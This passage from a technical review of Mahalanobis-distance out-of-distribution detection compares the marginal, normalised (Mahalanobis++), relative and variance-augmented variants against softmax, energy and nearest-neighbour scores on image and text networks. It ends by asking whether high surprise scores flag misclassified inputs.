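The two columns use slightly different directions because the class-based distance subtracts the class means before finding the directions. The classification test did not subtract the means, so its results should be compared with those for the marginal distance. The same 503 directions that are nearly useless for classifying images detect OOD images with an AUROC of 93.94%.

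The marginal distance comes so close to the original because ten class means can differ from the overall mean in at most nine dimensions. The overall covariance is the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means. If we rescale the traces so that the tied covariance is 1 in every direction, the two covariances differ only in those nine dimensions. The two distances then have identical terms in the other 503, so knowing the classes can affect only a small part of the score. This reasoning doesn't carry over to ImageNet, whose 1,000 class means can differ in up to 999 dimensions, enough to cover all of a layer with 768 neurons and nearly all of one with 1,024.

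When both versions used input adjustment and several layers and were tuned on the test outliers, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.8 percentage points in all 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers. The differences were much larger when the versions were tuned on other outliers, and each version did better in some cases. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN and tested on TinyImageNet, the marginal version reached 85.1% and the original 58.4%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuned on LSUN and tested on SVHN, the marginal version reached 78.8% and the original 97.9%. Class information also helped against some attacks. On DeepFool images for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the original reached 85.3% and the marginal version 73.5%.

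If the Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence use different information, combining them should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi added the ODIN score to the marginal distance and found that this usually improved detection. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, ODIN alone reached an AUROC of 81.1%, the marginal distance 88.1% and the combination 96.9%. But in the same test on CIFAR-100, where ODIN was close to chance at 51.7%, adding it to the marginal distance lowered the AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4%.

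These experiments show that the detector often works without class information. They don't explain why OOD inputs vary so much in directions where the training data hardly vary.

### The useful directions differ between networks

Later work finds the same pattern in some networks but not all. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) studied pretrained vision transformers (ViTs) with ImageNet as the normal data. They recalculated the false positive rate using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions, gradually changing how many they included. One ViT, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached its lowest rate mainly with low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi would expect. Some other networks needed only a few of the highest-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

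A large average gap between normal and OOD inputs did not guarantee good detection either. The network BEiTv2 had larger gaps in many directions than another version of the same network, but its false positive rate was no better. Detection depends on how the gap compares with the variation among normal inputs, and Janiak and colleagues show that this variation has two sources. They write the squared Mahalanobis distance as the squared Euclidean distance multiplied by a weighted average of 1/λ_i, where the weights are the shares of the deviation in each direction.

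Suppose two normal inputs both lie at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. If the first deviates only along a direction with a variance of 4, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1. If the second has 1% of its squared deviation along a direction with a variance of 0.01 and the rest along the first direction, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.99. Scores can therefore vary because inputs lie at different Euclidean distances from the mean or because they deviate in different directions.

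Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the normal data that predicts how well the detector works. They found that detection was better in networks where the product of two quantities, local intrinsic dimensionality and spectral slope, was smaller. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data fill around a typical trace. It is 2 if doubling the radius around a trace takes in four times as many neighbours, and 3 if it takes in eight times as many. The spectral slope measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. This is a correlation between networks, so it does not show that reducing the product in a given network would improve detection.

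### Mahalanobis++ removes the length of the trace

Müller and Hein found that the varying trace lengths also explain many of the detector's errors. In SwinV2-B, images with longer traces tended to have larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images came from ImageNet. Many OOD images had short traces, so the detector accepted them. Artificially lengthening the OOD traces improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

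A tied covariance can cause this. For example, class A might have a mean trace of length 10 and a standard deviation of 1 at right angles to the mean, while class B has a mean trace of length 40 and a standard deviation of 4. The tied variance is then 8.5, so the tied standard deviation is 2.9. An OOD trace that lies 5 to the side of class A's mean is five of that class's standard deviations away, while an in-distribution trace that lies 5 to the side of class B's mean is only 1.25 of its class's standard deviations away. The detector gives both traces a distance of 1.7.

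Mahalanobis++ divides each trace by its length before any other calculation:

â(x) = a(x) / ‖a(x)‖

This step, called L2 normalisation, keeps the direction of the trace and sets its length to 1. The detector then estimates the class means and the tied covariance from the normalised traces, and normalises each new trace before scoring it. In the example, both classes now have a standard deviation of about 0.1 to the side. The OOD trace lies about 4.5 standard deviations to the side of class A's mean, and the normal trace lies about 1.2 to the side of class B's, so the detector can distinguish them.

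Normalised traces lie on the surface of a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. But most points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian also have nearly the same length, so normalising the traces can make them closer to Gaussian. It made the tails lighter in SwinV2-B and DeiT3, and the score for differences in variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 in DeiT3. The score stayed at 0.05 for the ViT.

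Normalisation also spread the errors on normal images more evenly across classes. With a threshold that rejects 5% of the ImageNet test images, SwinV2-B's detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. A random sample of the same size would come from about 920 classes, so normalisation reduced the bias against some classes but did not remove it.

Müller and Hein compared both detectors on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. The table gives false positive rates in per cent for some of the networks. NINCO's creators removed images that belong to ImageNet classes, but most of the other datasets are contaminated with such images.

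| Network | Five datasets: original | Five datasets: normalised | NINCO: original | NINCO: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 18.4 |
| DeiT3-B16 | 39.8 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 | 98.3 | 59.6 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
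| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

Across the five datasets, normalisation helped on 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the average rate by 7.6 percentage points. The rate for the ResNet-50 with contrastive training fell by 51 points, and without that network the average reduction would be about 6.6 points.

Two of the three networks that got worse are ViTs trained with augreg, whose trace lengths were already close to what a Gaussian model predicts. This supports the explanation that normalisation works by correcting the lengths. The covariance matrix still contributes, since a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training traces after normalisation had an average false positive rate of 48.9%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++.

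The original detector also failed on some artificial images that should be easy to reject, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce weak activations and short traces. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of artificial image and counted a failure for each kind on which the false positive rate reached 10%. Normalisation reduced the failures from 10 to zero for a SwinV2 network and from 14 to zero for a ViT trained on images and captions.

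*MahaVar* confirms the gain in a separate comparison. Normalisation raised the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks from 80.24% to 87.75%. For a small ResNet, it raised the AUROC from 66.85% to 82.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.12% to 90.80% on CIFAR-10.

The gain was smaller for the 12 transformers that Janiak and colleagues compared, where normalisation lowered the average false positive rate from 37.2% to 36.0%. They argue that setting every length to 1 is too rigid and divide each trace by a power of its length:

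φ(a) = a / ‖a‖^β

With β = 0 the traces stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. Values between 0 and 1 reduce the differences in length, and negative values increase them.

They choose β for each network using only normal data. They calculate the product of local dimension and spectral slope for a range of β values and look for the point where the curve turns. This point is often a maximum, although smaller products went with better detection when they compared networks. They acknowledge that this relation need not hold within one network. The rule lowered the average false positive rate to 35.3%. For a large ViT, full normalisation (β = 1) raised the rate from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen β left it at 25.3%.

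### Neural collapse

Training can also change how the activations within each class are distributed. Papyan and colleagues first observed a pattern called neural collapse late in training, in which the activations of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and from each other. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The softmax weight vectors line up with the class means, so the classifier in effect picks the nearest mean. Networks usually show only part of this pattern.

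Tighter classes make the Mahalanobis distance more useful only if training pulls OOD inputs, which the network never saw, proportionally less towards the class mean than normal inputs. If every normal trace moves halfway towards its class mean, the standard deviations also halve, and the Mahalanobis distances of normal inputs stay the same. An OOD trace that stays where it was is now twice as many standard deviations away, so detection improves. If training also pulls the OOD trace halfway towards the mean, its distance stays the same, and if training pulls it in further than that, detection gets worse.

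*MahaVar* argues that the geometry of collapse helps. When classes are compact and equally spaced, a normal input lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary widely. The paper proves that these distances vary more for a normal input than for an OOD input if the OOD trace is nearly at right angles to all the class means. Adding this variation to the Mahalanobis++ score raised the AUROC by 1.19 and 1.20 percentage points on two ImageNet networks with more neurons than classes, but by only 0.30 on a ViT with 768 neurons, too few for 1,000 equally spaced means. These results fit the theory, but they come from only three networks. They show that the spacing of the classes contains useful information, but not that further collapse would improve the ordinary distance.

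*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by measuring collapse in two parts of the same small vision transformer. The average detection error was 83.16% in the more collapsed part and 90.89% in the less collapsed part. Over half of this difference comes from one of the eight OOD datasets, CIFAR-100, where the errors were 60.81% and 96.76%. Features from the less collapsed part were better for classifying new kinds of images, with an average error of 52.63% compared with 63.53%.

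*Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each trace towards its class mean, had the opposite effect on detection. Average AUROC was 93.66% with the penalty and 94.83% without it, but each figure comes from a single training run. Five runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the 1.17-point difference could easily be chance, although the run without the penalty scored higher than all five. The final score also comes from a small trained network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, so the result does not isolate the effect on the distance. The proposed explanations, less space between the classes and a distorted covariance matrix, remain untested.

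Researchers even disagree about what earlier work found. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the finding that collapse-like activations make OOD inputs harder to separate, while Müller and Hein cite the same group for the hypothesis that early collapse may improve detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also reports that networks trained on data from a single domain show severe "dimensional collapse", in which activations occupy only a few directions. If OOD activations fall into those same directions, the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful no longer help.

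The evidence so far does not support a general rule in either direction. A convincing test would train several networks at each level of collapse, change nothing else, and measure how far both normal and OOD traces move.

### A wrong model can still rank inputs well

The distance often ranks inputs better when the traces are closer to Gaussian, as it did for SwinV2-B, but not always, so a tester has to check this for each network. The marginal distance models ten separate classes as a single Gaussian cloud, which is a poorer fit than one cloud per class, yet it detected SVHN images just as well. Janiak and colleagues found that moderate positive values of β often bring the traces closer to a Gaussian, but in some cases a negative β, which exaggerates the differences in length, separated normal and OOD inputs better.

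Even a perfect Gaussian model would not guarantee good detection, because it describes only the in-distribution data. If an OOD image's activations almost equal a class mean, its distance is close to zero however well the model fits.

Whether the activations are Gaussian matters more when a tester interprets the distance as a probability. In the example with two groups of images, a threshold of 155 taken from the chi-squared distribution would reject about 47% of normal inputs instead of the intended 5%. A tester can avoid this error, without assuming a Gaussian distribution, by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal inputs.

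## When does the Mahalanobis detector fail, and which corrections help?

The Mahalanobis detector performs worst on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-100, because the two datasets contain similar photographs but different classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues report an AUROC of 74.91% for the detector on this pair, compared with 80.14% for the softmax confidence of the same network, a Wide ResNet.

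### Shared directions hide the difference

Ren and colleagues split the squared distance into contributions from each principal direction. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 images lay farther out on average than the CIFAR-100 test images. The two sets hardly differed in the other directions, but those directions still add an amount to each distance that varies from image to image, and this variation can hide the difference in the first 120.

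Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite with a CIFAR-10 network, where pictures of house numbers stood out in the directions with little variance. For the near-OOD pair, using only the 76 directions with the most variance raised the AUROC to 79.72%. The marginal distance, which ignores the classes, had worked as well as the original distance on house numbers, but its AUROC on the near-OOD pair was only 52.88%, close to chance.

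Ren and colleagues show the effect in its simplest form with simulated traces of 1,024 neurons for two classes. The first neuron averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the remaining 1,023 average 0 in both. Every neuron has a standard deviation of 0.25. In the OOD traces, the first neuron averages −3 or 3, and the others are unchanged.

On the first neuron, the OOD traces are about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so that neuron alone would separate the two groups perfectly. But this gap adds only about 64 to the squared distance, while the squared distances of normal traces average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. Many normal traces therefore score higher than many OOD traces, and the AUROC was 83.13%.

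### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The correction that Ren and colleagues propose is to subtract whatever distance an input has from the training data as a whole. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training traces, ignoring the labels, and define the relative Mahalanobis distance to class c as

R_c(x) = D_c²(x) − D_0²(x).

Here D_c is the usual distance to the mean of class c with the tied covariance, and D_0 is the distance to the overall mean with the overall covariance. The surprise score is the smallest R_c over all classes. Apart from a constant, R_c is −2 times the logarithm of the ratio of class c's density to the overall Gaussian's density, so a lower score means that some class fits the input better relative to the training data as a whole.

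In the simulation, the first neuron's overall variance is 1.0625, the sum of the variance within a class (0.0625) and the variance between the class means (1). The other neurons have the same mean and variance in both Gaussians. The table compares an in-distribution input that deviates a lot from the mean in these other neurons with an OOD input that deviates slightly less than average in them.

| Contribution to the squared distance | Normal input, first neuron at 1 | OOD input, first neuron at 3 |
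|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons, in both distances | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| First neuron, from the class mean | 0 | 64 |
| First neuron, from the overall mean | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| Plain squared distance | 1,090 | 1,064 |
| Relative distance | −0.9 | 55.5 |

The plain distance ranks the normal input as more unusual than the OOD input. In the relative distance, the shared neurons' contributions cancel, and the OOD input scores clearly higher. The relative distance raised the AUROC in the simulation to 100%.

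The cancellation also removes information. The class-based and marginal distances differ only in the directions that separate the class means, of which CIFAR-10 has at most nine. An input that is unusual only in other directions gets an ordinary relative distance, however far it lies from the training data. In the simulation, raising the contribution of the shared neurons from 1,090 to 5,000 would leave the relative distance at −0.9. Pictures of house numbers are unusual mainly in these other directions, so the relative distance may detect them poorly.

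The table gives some of the AUROCs, in per cent, that Ren and colleagues report. The genomic data are short DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, and sequences from 60 other classes serve as OOD data. A pre-trained network has learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tuning continues its training on the data for the task. A network that has not been fine-tuned has no softmax output for the task.

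| Network | Normal data | OOD data | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Small convolutional network | 10 bacteria | 60 bacteria | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| ViT, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |

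The relative distance performs much better than the plain one on the genomic data and for the ViT without fine-tuning. It beats softmax confidence by a smaller margin, 0.4 to 2.5 points in this table. During training on the genomic data, the relative distance improved along with the network's accuracy and then levelled off, while the plain distance fell back towards chance.

The plain distance was slightly better for the fine-tuned ViT. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

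### A wider test of the relative distance

Janiak and colleagues compared the two distances on 22 vision transformers with ImageNet as the normal data. Their results support the suspicion about fine-tuning. The relative distance lowered the average false positive rate (at a 95% true positive rate) only from 38.9% to 38.3% for the 17 networks that finished their training on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, but from 48.1% to 39.0% for the other five.

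DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, was the exception among those five. Its rate was 33.8% with the plain distance and 41.4% with the relative one, for reasons that are unclear.

The benefit also depends on the OOD images. The table gives the false positive rates (%), averaged over all 22 networks, for two near-OOD datasets and one far-OOD dataset.

| OOD dataset | Plain | Relative | Networks improved |
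|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 47.3 | 42.9 | 17 of 22 |
| SSB-Hard (near) | 77.0 | 78.8 | 5 of 22 |
| Textures (far) | 39.4 | 36.9 | 12 of 22 |

The relative distance usually helped on NINCO and usually hurt on SSB-Hard, although OOD researchers class both as near-OOD, so it does not reliably fix near-OOD failure. Neither distance works well on SSB-Hard, where every network accepted more than 58% of the OOD images.

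### Dropping directions with little variance

A simpler correction removes uninformative directions instead of subtracting their contribution. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) applies it to encoders trained to match images with captions but not trained on the task at hand. Many of such an encoder's features may barely vary across the new images, and dividing by their tiny variances magnifies noise.

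Some detectors keep only the directions with the most variance, enough to cover 99% of the total, or 95% if the variance falls off slowly. Suppose four directions have variances of 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1. The first two cover 99% of the total, so the detector drops the other two. A shift of 1 along the last direction would add 10 to the squared Mahalanobis distance if all four directions were kept, but it adds nothing once that direction is dropped.

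Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tumours. MIDOG is hard for these encoders, which were right 22% to 32% of the time when they sorted its breast cancer images into three classes using only written descriptions. Across the near-OOD and far-OOD tests, the reduced distance, which drops some directions, had a better average result than both the plain Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 cases. The experiment did not compare it with any other method, including the relative distance and Mahalanobis++.

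Dropping the low-variance directions would have removed most of the OOD signal in the ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied. Whether to drop them in a given network depends on whether they respond to OOD inputs or contain only noise. Training data alone cannot show which is true, because it contains no OOD inputs.

### Variance of the distances to the classes

A normal image usually lies much closer to one class mean than to all the others, and this contrast is weaker for an OOD image. *MahaVar* therefore adds the variance of the squared distances to the Mahalanobis++ score:

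S(x) = −min_c D_c² + α Var_c(D_c²)

The minimum and the variance are taken over the classes, the positive number α weights the variance, and a high score means the input looks normal. Suppose a normal input has squared distances of 20, 60, 60 and 60 to four classes, and an OOD input has 20, 40, 40 and 40. The nearest distance is the same, so the standard detector gives both inputs the same score. The variances are 300 and 75. With an α of 0.05, the scores are −5 for the normal input and −16.25 for the OOD input.

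The argument for expecting this signal comes from neural collapse, in which training pulls each class towards its mean and spaces the means evenly. *MahaVar* works out the ideal case for Euclidean distances, with traces that are centred on the overall mean and scaled to length 1. The variance of the squared distances is then

4R²ρ / (C − 1),

where C is the number of classes and R is the distance of each class mean from the centre. The quantity ρ is the share of the trace's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. If the whole trace lies in that space, ρ is 1. If half of its squared length points elsewhere, ρ is 0.5 and the variance is half as large.

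A normal trace close to its class mean has a ρ near 1. Training doesn't force an OOD trace into the space spanned by the class means, so its ρ can be lower. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many neurons as classes, ρ was higher on average for normal inputs than for OOD inputs. When there are fewer neurons than classes, the class means can span the whole activation space, in which case ρ is 1 for every input. This may be why the method gained so little on the ViT with 768 neurons and 1,000 classes.

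Adding the variance lowered the false positive rate of Mahalanobis++, averaged over three ImageNet networks, from 61.95% to 59.03% on NINCO and from 78.45% to 75.87% on SSB-Hard. On iNaturalist, a far-OOD collection of plant photographs, the rate fell from 22.22% to 16.12%, but on Textures it rose slightly, from 35.26% to 35.83%. The variance is useful only as an addition, since it had an AUROC of 59.91% when used alone as a score.

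A user also has to choose α, and *MahaVar* chooses it with OOD images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. The best value was between 0.05 and 0.1 for the three networks. At 0.2, the validation AUROC for the ResNet-50 fell from 92.75% to 89.30%. On the same network, a variant that uses a ratio and needs no α had an AUROC of 88.40%, compared with 88.24% for the tuned score, so the gain there doesn't seem to depend on the tuning.

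In the same experiments on three networks, using the covariance matrix added only 0.36 points to the average AUROC. With normalised traces, the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean had an average AUROC of 87.39%, and the Mahalanobis distance 87.75%. Most of Mahalanobis++'s performance on these networks therefore comes from normalising the traces and measuring the distance to class means.

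### Nearest neighbours and softmax scores

The main distance-based alternative to the Mahalanobis detector compares a new trace with its nearest training traces. *MM++* (2026) defines this detector's score as the negative distance from the new trace to the k-th nearest training trace, such as the 50th. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places this method at the opposite extreme from the Mahalanobis detector because it assumes almost nothing about the overall shape of the data.

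This flexibility requires more memory. For ImageNet and a layer of 2,048 neurons, storing every training trace takes about 2.6 billion numbers, compared with about 6 million for the class means and tied covariance together. Bolluyt and Comaniciu point out that the search for neighbours also has to run for every new input.

Other detectors use the class scores that the network calculates just before the softmax step. The simplest one takes the highest softmax probability, and another takes the highest class score. The energy score combines all of them:

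E(x) = T log Σ_c exp(z_c / T)

Here z_c is the score for class c and T is a constant, often 1. An input with class scores of 8 and 12 gets the same softmax probabilities as one with scores of 1 and 5, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Their energy scores are about 12 and 5, so the energy score still reflects the second input's weak class activations.

ViM combines both kinds of information. It measures how much of a trace lies outside the main directions of the training data and adds this to the class scores as an extra class.

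*MahaVar* compares 17 detectors on a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets, and on a ResNet-50 and two transformers for ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC (%) of each detector discussed here.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.94 | 78.71 | 80.75 |
| Energy | 90.11 | 80.26 | 73.61 |
| Nearest neighbours | **91.81** | 78.35 | 83.36 |
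| ViM | 90.07 | 79.16 | 85.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.12 | 66.85 | 80.24 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.80 | 82.75 | 87.75 |
| MahaVar | 91.12 | **83.80** | **88.64** |

The original Mahalanobis detector does worse than the highest softmax probability on all three datasets, and by nearly 12 points on CIFAR-100. With normalised traces, it does better on all three. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours have the highest AUROC, only 0.69 points above MahaVar, while the energy score has the lowest false positive rate, 39.78% compared with 45.56% for MahaVar. This comparison doesn't include the relative distance.

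Janiak and colleagues do include it. Their comparison covers 21 transformers, with ImageNet as the normal data. The table gives average false positive rates in per cent.

| Detector | Five OOD datasets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Highest class score | 49.6 | 63.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| ViM | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.4 | 46.5 |
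| Mahalanobis++ | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | **37.5** | **42.1** |

Over the five datasets, ViM and the three corrected Mahalanobis scores are within a point of each other. On NINCO, the relative scores are about nine points better than ViM. Normalising the traces before calculating the relative distance helps a little more.

Averaged over the five datasets, Mahalanobis++ had a lower false positive rate than nearest neighbours on all 21 networks, and the plain Mahalanobis distance had a lower rate on 16. So for large ImageNet transformers, storing all the training traces has no advantage over storing a mean for each class and one covariance matrix.

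The plain distance did worse than the highest softmax probability on only three of the 21 networks. None of the three was last trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. On one of them, a version of EVA02 fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet-21k, the false positive rate was 56.5% with the plain distance, 44.6% with softmax and 36.7% with the relative distance.

### Rankings change with the network and the type of shift

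Results on small image datasets are less favourable to the Mahalanobis family. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The networks were either VGG-13s, an older convolutional design, trained from scratch, or fine-tuned ViTs.

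They used CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, to measure how far each OOD dataset was from the training data, and sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups. A dataset's group depends on the training data. House numbers, for example, are in the middle group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for TinyImageNet. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

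| Shift | Most frequent winners on VGG-13 | Most frequent winners on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest class score | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

On VGG-13, the best detectors for larger shifts compare a trace with the geometry of the classes. CTM uses the angle between the trace and the class means, fDBD uses the distance to the boundary between classes, and NNGuide weights the energy score by similarity to the nearest training traces. On the ViT, several of the best detectors measure what remains of a trace after removing the directions in which the training data vary most. The residual score is the length of that remainder, and kernel PCA does something similar with curved directions.

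Neither Mahalanobis score was consistently among the best. Mahalanobis++ beat the original in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but it rarely reached the top group of scores. The original reached that group for some far shifts when VGG-13 was trained with a loss function that lets it abstain, so the training method also matters. The study's 22 scores didn't include plain nearest neighbours or the relative Mahalanobis distance, so its results don't show how those two would rank.

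Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier got different results in an additional test on 47 ImageNet networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of the comparisons, more often than any other, and the original Mahalanobis score was best in 6%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a harder test, where the OOD images come from the ImageNet validation set. On every network, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best of the 21 tested or within 2.3 points of the best. But the lowest false positive rate for any detector on any network was 64.4%, so even the top-ranked detectors accepted nearly two thirds or more of these near-OOD images as in-distribution.

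The quality of the OOD datasets also affects measured error rates. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 of these datasets lowered the average false positive rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. Uncleaned datasets therefore make detectors look worse than they are, and error rates measured on them are comparable only within the same study.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are an intermediate case. On the ResNet-50 in the *MahaVar* comparison, the best scores came from ASH-S and SCALE, which rescale activations before calculating the energy. On Swin-B, a transformer, ASH-S had an AUROC of 23.22%, far below chance, and SCALE had 63.57%. MahaVar reached 88.24% on the ResNet-50 and 89.49% on Swin-B. SCALE may work better for someone who uses one ResNet, but the Mahalanobis score is safer for someone who expects to change networks.

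The evidence favours Mahalanobis detectors on large networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, if the user normalises the traces or uses the relative distance. The evidence for them is weakest on small convolutional networks trained from scratch, where energy and angle-based scores often do better. On pre-trained networks that have not been fine-tuned on the task, the plain distance is unreliable, and the relative distance usually helps.

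Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict the best scores for a new network from the degree of neural collapse in its training data, without any OOD images. They learned the prediction rule on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. The gap between the best score on this list and the best possible result was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed score. On the 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

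### Language models

The relative distance brought one of its largest gains on text. Ren and colleagues tested it with BERT, a language network, on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant where the OOD inputs fit none of the known categories. Without fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC from the plain distance's 75.48% to 91.98%. After fine-tuning, the choice of score hardly mattered, with AUROCs of 97.92% for the plain distance, 97.62% for the relative distance and 96.99% for softmax confidence.

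Fine-tuning did not always remove the problem. On a BERT-style network that Ren and colleagues trained on DNA sequences, the plain distance had an AUROC of only 55.87% after fine-tuning, compared with 72.04% for the relative distance and 72.02% for softmax confidence. These tests cover classification with fairly small networks from 2021 or earlier, so they do not show how well the distance works on the hidden layers of current chatbots, which generate text and have no fixed set of classes.

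A generative model produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so the user first has to combine a text's vectors into one. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a method that averages the token vectors of each text, fits one Gaussian to the averages of the training texts and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a new text's average from that Gaussian. This is the marginal distance, which uses no class means.

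Averaging activations over a text's tokens can hide what makes the text unusual. Suppose a neuron's activations are −1 and 1 for the two tokens of a normal text, and −5 and 5 for those of an OOD text. Both texts average 0, so the Mahalanobis distance cannot distinguish them, whatever the covariance matrix. The question-answering score of Kim and Yoo, which averages the word vectors of a paragraph, has the same weakness. *AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. In the example, weights of 0.1 on the first token and 0.9 on the second would give averages of 0.8 for the normal text and 4 for the OOD text.

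## Do high Mahalanobis scores find inputs that a model gets wrong?

OOD researchers test whether a score separates two collections of inputs, but a software tester usually wants to know whether the network's answer for an input is wrong. On Hyundai's road images, high MDSA scores went with worse segmentations. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found a similar tendency on five image classifiers. Accuracy fell as they added images from lowest to highest MDSA and rose when they reversed the order. But they compared these orderings only with random order, so they could not tell whether ranking images by a simpler score would reveal the errors sooner.

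### Why unusual inputs and errors differ

An input can have a high chance of being misclassified and still get an ordinary Mahalanobis score. In the softmax example, the two classes have mean activations of 2 and 6 on one neuron, with a shared variance of 1, and the network switches from the first class to the second at 4. An input at 3.9 gets the first label, but under the Gaussian model it has a 40% chance of belonging to the second class. It is only 1.9 standard deviations from the first mean. In a layer of 128 such neurons, squared distances average 128 with a standard deviation of 16. This neuron adds 3.6 to the total instead of its usual 1, an increase much smaller than the normal variation from the other 127 neurons.

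An input at −4 is six standard deviations from the first mean. This raises its squared distance by 35, more than two standard deviations of the squared distance, so the score marks it as unusual. But the input is even farther from the second class, so the network assigns it to the first class with almost complete confidence. That label is correct if the input is an odd-looking member of the first class.

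MDSA does not compare the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the runner-up. At 3.9, the two squared distances are 3.61 and 4.41. For equally common classes with a tied covariance, half of the difference, 0.4, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, which are 60% and 40% here. Subtracting one squared distance from the other therefore only recovers what the softmax output already contains.

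Ma, Papadakis and colleagues reported weak results for LSA and DSA in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a year before MDSA appeared. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures, neither score had a Pearson correlation with misclassification stronger than 0.07, while the correlations for the highest softmax probability reached 0.44 and 0.49. They offer a similar explanation, suggesting that surprise scores select inputs from all over the activation space, while errors tend to occur near the boundaries between classes.

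Some inputs near a boundary have no single right answer, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being its label. More training data can help a network with unfamiliar inputs but not with truly ambiguous ones, because the image lacks the information needed to choose one label.

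Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous inputs. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The others included clear digits that the network was unsure about and images that weren't valid digits. They therefore built a generator of ambiguous images and compared 16 methods for spotting risky inputs. The methods that were best at detecting ambiguous images did worse on corrupted, adversarial and invalid ones, and vice versa.

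### Ranking inputs by the chance of an error

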